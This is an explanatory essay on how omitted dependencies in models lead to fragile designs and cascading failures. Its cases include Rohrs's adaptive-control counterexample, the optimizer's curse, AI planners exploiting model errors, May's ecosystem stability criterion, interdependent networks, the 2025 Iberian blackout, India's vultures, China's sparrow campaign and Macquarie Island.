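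Bode's integral, which the American engineer Hendrik Bode derived in the 1940s, explains part of the difficulty. Let |S(ω)| be the size of a disturbance's effect at frequency ω with feedback, divided by its size without feedback. A value of 0.1 means that feedback removes 90% of the effect, and a value above 1 means that feedback makes it worse. If the plant and controller are stable before anyone closes the loop, the closed loop is stable and the relative degree is at least two, then

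∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0.

Reducing disturbances at some frequencies therefore amplifies them at others, so a controller designed for known disturbances may be fragile to unfamiliar ones. In Rohrs's plant, a gain of 10 reduces the effect of a steady push to 5% of its former size, but makes a disturbance at 13 radians per second about four times as large. The designer's model has a relative degree of one, so the theorem does not apply to it, and feedback appears to reduce disturbances at every frequency.

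### Putting a bound on what the model omits

Engineers have several ways to protect a system against dynamics they have not modelled, but the guarantees require them to bound the model's error. In *robust control*, they write the real plant as the model multiplied by (1 + Δ) and state how large Δ could be at each frequency. Let T be the model's closed-loop response, which is 2k/(s + 1 + 2k) for Rohrs's plant. The real system is guaranteed to be stable if Δ and the model's loop are both stable and |Δ| × |T| is below 1 at every frequency.

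The size of Δ in Rohrs's plant peaks at about 1.16. A designer who knew only this maximum could guarantee stability for gains up to about 3.2. If they also knew how the error varied with frequency, they could raise that limit to about 17. A designer who wrongly assumed that Δ never exceeded 0.5 would find that every gain passed the test, because |T| is always below 1. The mathematics would be correct given that assumption, but the plant would be unstable at a gain of 18.

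Others have changed the rule by which adaptive controllers adjust their gains. Nguyen, in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, explains that these changes either limit the gains or add damping. His own version subtracts νy²k_y from the rate at which k_y changes, which pulls a large gain back towards zero. When adaptation is very fast, the controller behaves like one with a fixed feedback gain of 2/ν. He finds that ν must be at least 0.117 to stabilise Rohrs's plant. This corresponds to a gain of about 17, which agrees with the Routh test. At ν = 0.426 the system has a comfortable stability margin, but the output settles at about 90% of a constant target.

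He calculated 0.117 from the full plant, including the factor that the designer is assumed not to know about. His general guarantee also requires knowing a bound on the uncertainty in advance if that uncertainty could destabilise the plant. Choosing ν therefore means judging how wrong the model might be.

Flight tests of a newer design, *L1 adaptive control*, offer some reassurance. In tests based on Rohrs's counterexample, a small unmanned aircraft using this design remained stable and predictable when engineers injected unmodelled dynamics. This is good evidence about disturbances of that kind, but L1 guarantees also depend on stated bounds, and engineers can inject only what somebody has thought of. For its Space Launch System rocket, NASA cautiously added a simple adaptive element to a controller with fixed gains. The element raises the gain when the tracking error is excessive and lowers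 it when undesirable oscillations appear. In 2013, NASA tested it on an F/A-18 aircraft over more than 100 trajectories, including extreme scenarios.

### When the best option is an overestimate

Errors in a model can also mislead someone who makes a single choice with no feedback. James Smith and Robert Winkler named the problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose a ministry compares ten dam sites, each actually worth 100, using unbiased estimates whose errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 131, so if the ministry builds at that site, the dam will be worth about 31 less than estimated, on average. With 100 sites, the expected shortfall rises to about 50. Comparing more sites makes the highest estimate less reliable, even though each individual estimate is as accurate as before.

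If all the sites are equally good, the ministry's choice does no harm beyond making its budget unrealistic. The ministry can lose more when it understands some sites less well than others. Suppose one site is worth 100 and another 90. If both estimates have a standard error of 5, the ministry picks the worse site about 8% of the time. If the standard error for the worse site rises to 40, the ministry picks it about 40% of the time.

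Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting estimates towards the value expected beforehand, and adjusting noisier estimates more. If sites average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the estimation error also has a standard deviation of 20, an estimate of 130 should become 115. This removes the expected disappointment if those figures are right. Like the bound in robust control, the figures must come from a source other than the estimate.

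An omitted harm is an especially awkward error because it always makes an option look better. Suppose the ten sites are equally productive and all would damage a fishery, but the survey detects the damage at only nine. The tenth will look cheapest because its estimate leaves out the cost of compensation, and the ministry will choose it. Manheim's point that selecting high scores partly selects for error applies especially strongly here, because one missed dependency among ten decides the outcome.

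AI systems that plan with a learned model face the same problem on a larger scale. They predict the results of many action sequences and carry out the one with the best predicted score. Klassen and colleagues (2022) raise the concern that their plans may have effects the model does not predict. Suppose a warehouse robot's model is right about 999 routes but wrongly predicts that one blocked route is open and shorter than all the others. A robot that searches for the shortest route will choose the blocked one every time, while a robot that chose routes at random would seldom choose it.

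Designers can train several models on the same data and penalise plans for which the models' predictions differ. This helps in situations that the data cover poorly, because the predictions are likely to differ there. It helps much less when the data omit a variable entirely. For example, if a warehouse's logs record where every crate stood but not which doors people use to escape a fire, all the models may predict good results from putting crates in front of the fire door.

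## How does damage spread through dependencies nobody has mapped?

Crates in front of a fire door do no harm until there is a fire. Many unmapped dependencies are similarly harmless until something triggers them, and the damage then depends on what else is connected to them. A *cascade* occurs when a failure in one part of a system causes failures in the parts that depend on it. Someone who understands each part on its own can still fail to predict a cascade, because it depends on how the parts are connected.

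### How many interactions a system can bear

In the 1960s most ecologists believed that ecosystems with many species and many links between them were more stable than simple ones. Robert May, a physicist turned ecologist, challenged this belief in his 1972 paper *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?*, which *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes as something of a polemic. May's model ignores nearly everything ecologists know about particular species.

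May considered S species whose populations are in balance. Left alone, each species returns to its usual number after a small disturbance, at a rate of 1. Each species also affects any other with probability C, the *connectance*, and the strength of the effect is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Whether a disturbance dies away depends on the eigenvalues of the table of effects, which play the same role as the solutions of the cubic for Rohrs's plant. For large S, they fill a disk of radius σ√(SC) centred on −1, so the system is stable if

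σ√(SC) < 1.

Each species receives about SC random pushes of size σ. Because some are positive and some negative, they add up to about σ√(SC), and the system is unstable if this exceeds the species' own tendency to recover, set here to 1. With S = 100 species and σ = 0.3, a connectance C of 0.10 gives 0.95, which is stable, and a connectance of 0.15 gives 1.16, which is not. No single link causes the difference. An ecologist who studied the unstable system but recorded only two-thirds of its links would calculate 0.95 and conclude that it was stable.

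Real food webs are not random, and ecologists have spent decades working out how much that matters. Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, kept the strengths of the effects the same but changed how they were paired:

| Interactions | Limit on σ√(SC) | Species possible if σ = 0.5 and C = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey | 2.75 | about 300 |
| Random | 1 | about 40 |
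| Mixture of competition and mutual benefit | 0.61 | about 15 |

When prey become more numerous, their predators multiply and eat more of them, which counteracts the original increase. Competition between two species instead amplifies a disturbance, because the species that becomes more numerous suppresses the other and so gains even more room to grow.

Allesina and Tang found that a realistic food web structure reduces stability, contrary to what ecologists had generally believed. In one set of simulations, predator-prey webs with randomly arranged links were stable at least half the time with up to 482 species. When the links followed the niche model, which is commonly used to imitate real food webs, the limit fell to 202. Other departures from May's assumptions can make his criterion fail altogether. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) lists several, including webs divided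 into compartments and effects that depend on population size. The criterion also covers only small disturbances near an existing balance. It is therefore a poor guide to whether a given ecosystem is about to collapse, but it shows that many individually harmless links can be dangerous together.

### Networks that need each other

May's links all belong to one system. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) considers two linked networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer, and each needs the other to work. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network.

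Suppose that links within each network are random and each node has four on average. On its own, the network of stations would keep a main cluster, which would shrink steadily, until only 25% of its nodes remained. The coupled networks collapse abruptly when about 61% remain, with the share of nodes still working falling from about 31% to zero.

The equations also show how a cascade proceeds. If an accident leaves 60% of the stations standing, some lose contact with the main cluster, and the working share falls to 53%. The computers that depend on the lost stations then fail, which breaks up the second network and reduces the share to 43%. The next round reduces it to 39%. The loss per round shrinks to 1.4 percentage points by the eighth round, when an observer might think the damage was dying out, but then grows again until nothing works after the fifteenth round.

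The team published the model in *Nature* in 2010 and used the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003 to motivate it. Power stations shut down and disabled parts of the communication network, which led to the loss of more power stations. But the engineer Janusz Bialek, in *Iberian blackout* (2026), lists the Italian blackout among those that spread as one transmission line tripped after another. The network model does not represent how current from a tripped line moves to parallel lines and may overload a line hundreds of miles away.

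*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) tested the effect of leaving out the physics of power flow. The team took a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes, connected some or all of them to a communication network, and knocked out 5% at random. In a model like Buldyrev's, which omits the physics, every added connection made the outcome worse. When the physics was included, connections usually helped, because the control centre could see which lines were overloaded and reduce supply or demand before more of them tripped. This held even when a loss of power could disable the communication equipment. More coupling was harmful only if a power node failed as soon as its communication node did, which the team considers unrealistic.

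*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) favours a moderate number of connections between networks that share load. A few connections let an overloaded network pass its excess to a neighbour, but too many expose it to the neighbour's overloads. These results differ mainly because some links carry a need for power, some a control signal and some excess load. A map that records only which parts are connected therefore does not show whether another connection would help.

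### Designs tuned to the expected

Optimisation can make a system fragile. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle describe systems that design or natural selection has shaped to perform well despite some hazard. Such systems cope well with the disturbances they were designed for, but are hypersensitive to design flaws and to disturbances nobody anticipated. The Internet is a common example. According to *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), it tolerates large swings in traffic but is highly sensitive to bugs in the network software.

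Carlson and Doyle's main illustration is a forest with firebreaks, and a simplified version shows how the fragility arises. The owner of 100 hectares can afford enough firebreaks to divide the forest into 12 blocks, and a fire burns the whole block where it starts. If 90% of sparks fall on the eastern half, the best plan is to make nine blocks there and three in the west. The average fire then burns 6.7 hectares, compared with 8.3 if all the blocks are equal. If a new road brings campers to the west and 90% of sparks fall there instead, the average fire burns 15.6 hectares under the optimised plan, but still 8.3 with equal blocks.

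*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* points out that a risk-averse designer can avoid total ruin. An owner who most wanted to limit the largest possible fire would choose equal blocks, which cap it at 8.3 hectares instead of 16.7, and accept a slightly higher average loss. The fragility therefore comes partly from choosing to minimise the average loss. Carlson and Doyle also claim that their mechanism explains why failure sizes often follow a power law, with many small events and a few enormous ones. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that their derivation assumes other power laws. This objection weakens the statistical claim, but the forest above is fragile without any power law.

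The ecologists C. S. Holling and Gary Meffe described a slower version of the problem in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management* (1996). A manager suppresses some natural variation, such as floods, pests or fires, and at first this works. But the variation helped maintain the system, which gradually becomes less able to absorb disturbance. Meanwhile, the agency focuses on doing the same job more cheaply, and people build homes and businesses that depend on its continued success.

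Forest fires in the United States are the standard example. In 1935 the US Forest Service adopted a policy of controlling every fire by ten o'clock the next morning. Before then, many dry pine forests had frequent low fires, which burned dead needles and saplings but spared the large trees. As crews put those fires out, the fuel accumulated. The intensity of a fire front, in kilowatts per metre of its length, is H × w × r, where H is the heat from a kilogram of fuel (about 18,000 kilojoules), w is the fuel burned per square metre and r is the speed of the front. At 0.05 metres a second, 0.4 kilograms of fuel per square metre gives 360 kilowatts per metre, about the most that crews with hand tools can fight at close range. Three times the fuel at the same speed gives 1,080 kilowatts per metre. Crews still catch most fires, but those that escape tend to do so in hot, windy weather, when there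 is also more to burn.

This account does not fit every forest. Yellowstone's lodgepole pine forests burned rarely but severely long before anyone fought fires there, so suppression has changed them much less. A warmer and drier climate also makes large fires more likely, whether or not fire suppression has let fuel build up.

### Shifts that do not reverse

The river below the hypothetical dam floods its plain again as soon as its peak flow recovers, but some systems do not return to their earlier state so easily. *Hysteresis* means that a system's state depends on its history as well as present conditions, so undoing a change may not undo its effect.

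Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock modelled this for lakes in *Management of Eutrophication for Lakes Subject to Potentially Irreversible Change* (1999). Phosphorus from farms feeds algae, which can turn a clear lake murky. In a simple form of their model, the amount of phosphorus in the water, x, changes at a rate of

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²).

Here a is the inflow from the land, and bx is what the lake loses downstream and to its bed. The last term is phosphorus that the sediment releases back into the water. It grows quickly once there is enough algae to deprive the deep water of oxygen. With b = 0.52, the lake settles at these levels:

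| Inflow, a | Phosphorus after the inflow has risen from zero | Phosphorus after it has fallen from a high level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.25 |
| 0.06 | 0.17 | 1.37 |
| 0.07 | 0.24 | 1.42 |
| 0.08 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

As farmers increase the inflow from 0.01 to 0.07, the water changes gradually, which is one reason people notice the danger late. The clear state disappears at about 0.074. Going back to 0.07 barely helps, because the sediment now supplies enough phosphorus to keep the lake murky. To clear the lake again, the farmers have to reduce the inflow to just under 0.02, about a quarter of the level that caused the shift. If b were below 0.5, the lake would remain murky even with no inflow at all.

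It is unclear how common such thresholds are. *Thresholds for Ecological Responses to Global Change Do Not Emerge from Empirical Data* (Hillebrand et al., 2020) examined more than 4,600 measured effects of environmental change and rarely detected a threshold. Natural variation can hide thresholds, so this result does not rule them out. But it suggests that managers should be cautious about naming a level of pressure below which nothing will happen, since damage may simply grow with the pressure.

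### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more general account of accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which draws heavily on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A system has *interactive complexity* if its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot easily see or understand. It has *tight coupling* if one event follows quickly from another, with little slack and few chances to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both will eventually have a serious accident, because small failures will combine in a way nobody has considered. A plant with 50 components has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, so engineers cannot test every combination. Extra safety devices may help, but they also add components and so increase the number of combinations.

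Perrow used the term "eco-system accident" for cases in which systems that people thought were independent turn out to share an environment. In 1980 an oil rig on Lake Peigneur in Louisiana drilled into a salt mine beneath the lake. The lake drained into the mine, but everyone underground escaped. The drillers and the miners each had a model of their own operation, but the accident depended on where the well met the mine.

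Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled operations for years with very few serious accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, and credited constant training, overlapping checks, and a willingness to let whoever knows most about a problem take charge in an emergency, regardless of rank. Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and concluded that the near misses he found fitted Perrow's better.

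Perrow's theory is hard to refute because it gives no accident rate, so thirty safe years at a plant are consistent with it. The Berkeley group's evidence is strongest for dangers that crews can rehearse, such as landings, which a carrier's crew practises every day. It is weaker for accidents like Lake Peigneur, which nobody could have practised for.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in under 90 seconds, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the final report by a 49-member expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls the event the first of its kind. The grids collapsed because the voltage was too high, which made power plants disconnect in a cascade.

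Voltage on an alternating-current grid depends on *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between the grid and attached equipment without doing useful work. If the grid produces more reactive power than its equipment absorbs, the voltage rises. A transmission line produces reactive power when it carries little current and absorbs it when it carries a lot.

Twice in the half hour before the collapse, power began to oscillate across the grid. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure, which included reconnecting lines and reducing exports, and the oscillations died down. But this left less current spread over more lines, so the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some *shunt reactors*, devices that absorb reactive power, because the oscillations had temporarily pulled the voltage down. ENTSO-E's briefing *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the procedure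 as successful in damping the oscillations and the higher voltage as a natural result, still within the operating range.

From 12:32, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Most renewable plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they now absorbed less of it. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, put the change at about 100 megavars, the unit of reactive power. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting plants that had been supplying 355 megawatts and absorbing 165 megavars. This raised the voltage further. About 20 seconds later, plants supplying another 1,655 megawatts disconnected within two seconds. An automatic defence system then cut off customers to offset the lost generation. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that engineers had designed such defences mainly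 for shortages of power. Bialek notes that cutting off customers also removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose again.

Bialek writes that the rise in voltage was "not unexpected", yet he names overlooked interactions between oscillations and voltage as a direct cause. The operators knew that each step they took to damp the oscillations would raise the voltage, but their tools did not show how little further it could rise before plants began to disconnect.

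Some of the unmapped dependencies were inside the power plants. When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid was 417.9 kilovolts, below both the usual European limit of 420 and Spain's limit of 435. Albustami and Taha explain that a plant's protective relay often measures voltage behind a transformer, where control rooms generally do not monitor it. Standard security checks calculate voltages on the transmission grid and do not include these relays. Many of the relays also had settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid. Most rooftop solar panels were also invisible to both national and local operators. Investigators never established why another 208 megawatts of small wind and solar generation faded or disconnected in the last minute.

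Albustami and Taha simulated similar cascades on several test grids. On three of them, the events they expected to spread furthest disconnected 11, 4 and 17 plants. When they removed the relays that disconnect plants at a set voltage, only 3, 1 and 1 plants reached that voltage. The relays protecting each plant were therefore spreading the failure, much as Perrow warned. For 98% of the plants, operators who could measure only the transmission side lacked the data to declare the plant safe.

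Other weaknesses were known but poorly managed. Renewable plants could have adjusted their reactive power to hold the voltage steady, but the rules did not require it. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), the Spanish operator had identified this gap and was waiting for regulatory approval to change the rules. Several conventional plants that were supposed to control the voltage responded less than required, and they faced no financial penalty. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that such shortfalls had occurred in Spain before. El Español's *La CNMC prepara expedientes sancionadores para los posibles responsables del 'gran apagón'* (2026) reports that a government inquiry found fewer voltage-controlling plants running on the day of the blackout than on any other day that year.

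Operators also switched the shunt reactors by hand. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. *The Race between Protection and Control* (2026) cites the panel's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Spain's voltage limit made this worse because the grid could run at up to 435 kilovolts, and some plants were allowed to disconnect above that level.

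The parties still dispute who was responsible for the blackout. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, insists that it "did not fail" and accuses the regulator of being slow to update a voltage-control rule from 2000. The regulator denies this and says the existing means of control were sufficient (Cándido, *Spain's competition regulator adds renewables sector to sanctioning proceedings for 2025 blackout*). It has opened dozens of proceedings against companies, including Red Eléctrica. It found signs of rule-breaking, some of it long-standing, but says these do not in themselves show who caused the blackout (González, 2026, *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*).

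Albustami and Taha conclude that the minute-by-minute course of the event would have been hard to predict, but the mechanism was visible beforehand. They built a simulated grid of 2,000 nodes with the same weaknesses and screened 74 possible events before the voltage began to rise. Their method flagged 46 of them, including the drop in renewable output that later brought down the simulated grid. An operator with such a tool could have seen that the grid was fragile without knowing which event would bring it down.

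## What do cases from ecology and public health show?

Ecologists rarely have data as detailed as the second-by-second instrument records of the Iberian blackout. Nobody counted India's vultures before they died out, or China's sparrows before people killed them, so researchers have had to estimate decades later how much harm the losses caused, by comparing places that probably had many of the birds with places that probably had few.

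### A painkiller and India's vultures

Doctors have prescribed the painkiller diclofenac since the 1970s, but it was too expensive for livestock until a patent expired and Indian companies began selling generic versions. *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* (Frank and Sudarshan, 2024) dates its wide use on Indian cattle from 1994. The drug works on cattle in about 15 minutes and does not harm them.

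The farmers' model did not include the vultures that ate their dead cattle. India has more livestock than any other country, and Hindus do not eat cows, so owners left most carcasses for the vultures. A flock can strip a cow to the bone in 40 minutes, and a vulture's stomach acid kills most of the bacteria it swallows. India may once have had more than 50 million vultures, but their numbers fell by over 95% within a few years.

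A very small proportion of contaminated carcasses could have caused the vulture declines. A vulture that feeds every three days visits about 120 carcasses a year. If one carcass in 500 is lethal, the vulture's chance of surviving the year's meals is 0.998¹²⁰, or about 79%. If one in 200 is lethal, its chance is about 55%. These annual losses of 21% and 45% are close to the declines of 22–50% a year that *Diclofenac poisoning as a cause of vulture population declines* (Green, Newton and colleagues, 2004) reports for 2000–03.

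Conservationists first suspected an infectious disease, according to Science News' *Vanishing Vultures*. Chemistry World's *Researchers blame bird deaths on vet drug* reports that a journal was about to publish a paper blaming pesticides in 1999, but the paper was withdrawn because people thought a virus was responsible. In 2004, Oaks, Gilbert and colleagues identified the cause as diclofenac, a livestock drug, in *Diclofenac residues as the cause of vulture population decline in Pakistan*. They examined 259 dead vultures and found that 85% had uric acid deposits on their organs, a sign of kidney failure. After ruling out heavy metals, pesticides and several viruses, they asked 74 vets and drug sellers which livestock drugs they handled. Only diclofenac was both toxic to kidneys and easily absorbed from food. They found it in all 25 vultures they tested that had died of kidney failure, and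 in none of 13 others.

Researchers fed captive vultures meat from animals treated with diclofenac. Thirteen of the 20 birds died, including all ten that received the largest doses, while six birds that ate untreated meat survived. Their field data came only from Pakistan, but *Diclofenac poisoning is widespread in declining vulture populations across the Indian subcontinent* (2004) reported the same signs of poisoning in dead vultures from India and Nepal. India banned the veterinary use of diclofenac in 2006, though some farmers continued to treat cattle with doses meant for people.

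Frank and Sudarshan asked what the loss of the vultures did to people. They used maps of the birds' ranges to divide districts into those with much suitable habitat and those with little, and compared how death rates changed in each group. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change in the less affected places from the change in the more affected ones. It assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and their death rates did move together between 1988 and 1993. The result depends on which other trends the calculation allows for:

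| Districts compared | Trends allowed for | Extra deaths per 1,000 people a year, 2000–05 | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153 with complete records | Regional | 1.26 | 0.89 to 1.63 |
| 153 with complete records | Regional, plus a straight line for each state | 0.48 | 0.17 to 0.79 |
| 324, some with gaps | Regional | 0.72 | 0.35 to 1.09 |
| 324, some with gaps | Regional, plus a straight line for each state | 0.26 | −0.03 to 0.55 |

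States register deaths, so mortality would seem to rise in a state that began recording them more thoroughly. Controlling for state trends guards against this, but it also removes part of any real effect that grew steadily as the vultures disappeared. Frank and Sudarshan prefer the estimate of 0.48 extra deaths per 1,000 people, a rise of 4.7%. From it they estimate 104,386 extra deaths a year in districts with 430 million people. Applying that rate to all 430 million would give about twice as many, so they evidently apply it to only part of that population.

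Other evidence fits the explanation that carcasses spread disease. Death rates rose more in districts with many livestock, although the difference is no longer statistically clear after controlling for each state's year-by-year changes. Sales of rabies vaccine rose sharply after 1996, which is consistent with reports that feral dogs multiplied on the uneaten meat. Faecal bacteria in urban water more than doubled. But the mortality data cover deaths from all causes, so they cannot show how many people died from rabies or dirty water. The evidence is very strong that diclofenac killed the vultures and good that their loss killed many people, but the number of human deaths is much less certain.

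Nobody identified why the vultures were dying until ten years after the drug came into wide use on cattle, and economists published this estimate of the harm to people another twenty years later. They roughly calculate that incinerators for India's dead cows would cost about $768 million a year, around a ninetieth of the value they put on the lives lost. But farmers would have to bring the carcasses to the incinerators, and one in Delhi stood unused for years because nobody did.

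### China's campaign against sparrows

China's sparrow campaign had a clearer objective and much better-informed opponents. Farmers had told Mao Zedong that sparrows ate their grain, and in 1958 his government made the birds a main target of the Four Pests Campaign. People smashed nests and banged pans to keep birds in the air until they dropped dead. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that two billion sparrows died in two years.

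Sparrows eat grain, but they feed their chicks largely on insects, which can make up 70–80% of a fledgling's diet. The biologist Zhu Xi warned of this before the killing began, and cited a similar attempt by Frederick the Great in 1744 that reportedly ended in pest outbreaks. The government's model omitted this dependency because Mao rejected the advice of people who understood it, so the harm was what Suckling and colleagues call knowable.

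Nobody had counted the sparrows, so Frank and colleagues used modern sightings, climate and soil data to score how well each county would have suited them. They combined the scores with harvest records from 610 rural counties. A county one standard deviation above average suitability lost an extra 5.3% of its rice and 8.7% of its wheat between 1958 and 1961. Harvests of sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, did not fall in the same way.

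The state made the shortage worse by continuing to demand more grain from the counties where sparrows had been most common, probably because officials expected killing the birds to raise harvests. Average yearly deaths per 1,000 people rose from 12.3 to 21.2 in counties with above-average suitability for sparrows and from 11.8 to 17.9 in the rest, a difference of 2.8 deaths per 1,000 between the two increases. The gap was widest in 1960, when quotas were still high and harvests had already fallen.

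Frank and colleagues attribute 19.6% of the crop loss during the famine, and 1.95 million deaths, to the campaign against sparrows. That share of the loss is about 27 million tons over three years. Divided among two billion sparrows, it would mean each bird had been saving roughly 4.5 kilograms more grain a year than it ate.

The national totals are less certain than the comparison between counties, which shows only how much worse the sparrow-rich counties did than the others. To get a total, Frank and colleagues assume that harm rises in proportion to a county's suitability for sparrows. The mortality estimate also depends on the method. When they classify counties simply as high or low suitability, they find 5.1 extra deaths per 1,000 people a year over 1958–61, with a standard error of 2.2. When they use the full suitability score, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. There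 are also no good records of insect outbreaks, so the data link sparrows to pests only indirectly.

Even if the estimates are right, the campaign was a secondary cause of the famine. The famine killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, so 1.95 million deaths would be between 4% and 12% of the toll. Economists have also blamed grain exports, the quotas, and collective farming, which weakened the incentive to work. Frank and colleagues think killing the sparrows probably would not have caused all these deaths without the quotas.

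Insects were visibly spreading by 1959. That November the Chinese Academy of Sciences sent Mao a report on what sparrows eat, and in March 1960 he ordered people to stop killing them. So the government took about two years to recognise the harm to crops. It reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, though the evidence is thin.

### Scientific forestry in Germany

In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony tried to get as much timber and revenue as possible from state forests. They replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, all planted at the same time. The political scientist James C. Scott made this the opening example of *Seeing Like a State* (1998), his book on why large government schemes fail.

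Scott describes two omissions. The first was in the foresters' objective, which left out the grazing, fruit, firewood and medicinal plants that peasants took from the old woods, though everyone knew these existed. The second was in their model, because they did not realise how much the trees depended on soil that a mixed forest had built up over centuries. The first generation of spruce grew extremely well on that soil, which seemed to confirm the method. But spruce needles decompose slowly and make the soil more acidic, and a stand of identical trees is vulnerable to storms and beetles.

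Scott takes his figure for the loss from the German forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote in 1968 that two or three generations of pure spruce commonly reduced timber production by 20–30%. Foresters grade land by how tall trees grow on it at a given age, and Plochmann derived the loss from the drop in grade between generations. He thought the damage had taken about a century to become clear.

A forester who foresaw the loss might still have planted spruce. If the trees take 80 years to grow and the owner discounts future income at 3% a year, the first harvest is worth about 9.4% of its eventual price at planting, and the second, 160 years away, about 0.9%. Losing a quarter of the second harvest would therefore cost the owner only about 2% of what the first is worth. Spruce would be the better investment if it grew only slightly faster than the mixed forest, even in a model that represented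 the soil correctly.

It is unclear how far spruce itself was to blame. The British forester Julian Evans reviewed later rotations around the world in the 1990s and concluded that much of the Saxon decline came from planting spruce on unsuitable sites. Peasants also raked up fallen needles for animal bedding, which removed nutrients. Many European forests have grown faster in recent decades, probably helped by nitrogen pollution, so a second or third generation does not necessarily do worse. Scott also connects the decline with the word *Waldsterben*, or forest death, but Germans mostly used that word in the 1980s for damage they attributed to air pollution.

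The vulnerability to drought and insects is easier to confirm. After the drought of 2018, beetles killed spruce across much of central Germany. Thonfeld and colleagues (2022) estimated from satellite images that Germany lost about 500,000 hectares of tree cover, most of it conifers, between January 2018 and April 2021.

### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

In the nineteenth century, sailors brought cats and rabbits to Macquarie Island, halfway between Australia and Antarctica. The cats ate both the rabbits and the island's seabirds. In 1978, conservation managers began controlling the rabbits with the myxoma virus, and the rabbit population fell from about 130,000 to fewer than 20,000. The cats then ate more seabirds, so the managers set out to eradicate the cats to protect the birds, and had succeeded by 2001.

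The rabbits recovered and stripped the island's slopes of vegetation. The damage took about six years to become extensive. Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, measured it with rabbit counts, vegetation plots and satellite images. They reported changes across nearly 40% of the island by 2007, about half of them moderate or severe, and expected further conservation work to cost over A$24 million.

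The managers knew that cats ate rabbits, and relied on the virus to keep the rabbits down. Researchers dispute whether removing the cats caused the rabbits to recover. In a reply later in 2009, John Dowding and colleagues argued that Bergstrom's team had exaggerated the role of the cats and that changes in the effect of the virus mattered more. There had been 130,000 rabbits in 1978, when the cats were still there, which supports their case. Bergstrom's team responded that the cats had helped to hold down a population already reduced by disease.

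Both explanations are plausible because a modest change in the death rate would have been enough to explain the increase. To grow from 20,000 to 130,000 in six years, the rabbits had to increase by about 37% a year. Any cause that killed an extra 27% of them each year would have kept their numbers steady. Either cats or a more effective virus could have done that. There was no similar island where the cats remained, so the counts cannot easily separate the two explanations.

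Bergstrom and colleagues concluded that agencies should plan for indirect effects before they remove a species. A University of Waikato blog post on their paper suggests that year-by-year funding makes such mistakes more likely because it encourages managers to deal with one pest at a time. The next campaign targeted rabbits, rats and mice together. Managers released another rabbit virus, dropped poison bait from helicopters in 2011, and sent in hunters with dogs. They declared the island free of all three pests in 2014. The bait also killed more than 2,000 native birds, deaths that managers had partly foreseen and accepted. Vegetation has since recovered, and seabirds have benefited from the removal of the cats and the other pests.

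### The cats of Borneo

The best-known story is partly legend. In the usual version, the World Health Organization sprayed DDT in Borneo to kill mosquitoes, the poison passed up the food chain from insects to lizards to cats, rats multiplied and spread plague, and the air force parachuted in 14,000 cats. Patrick O'Shaughnessy traced the sources in a 2008 article. Borneo did have a spraying programme against malaria in the 1950s, and a WHO bulletin recorded in 1963 that caterpillars were eating the thatched roofs of sprayed houses, apparently because the insecticide had killed the caterpillars' parasites. Some cats did die, and in 1960 a British aircraft dropped cats by parachute at Bario, a remote settlement in Sarawak. Newspapers at the time reported 23 cats. The evidence that the poison reached cats through the food chain is weak, since they may have swallowed it while licking their fur,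 and there is no good evidence of a plague epidemic.

### The interventions that nobody tells stories about

People remember these cases because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often things go wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 interventions cause serious harm, and historians write about half of the harmful ones and one in 200 of the rest. A reader would find about five disasters and five successes, and might conclude that half of all interventions cause serious harm when only 1% do.

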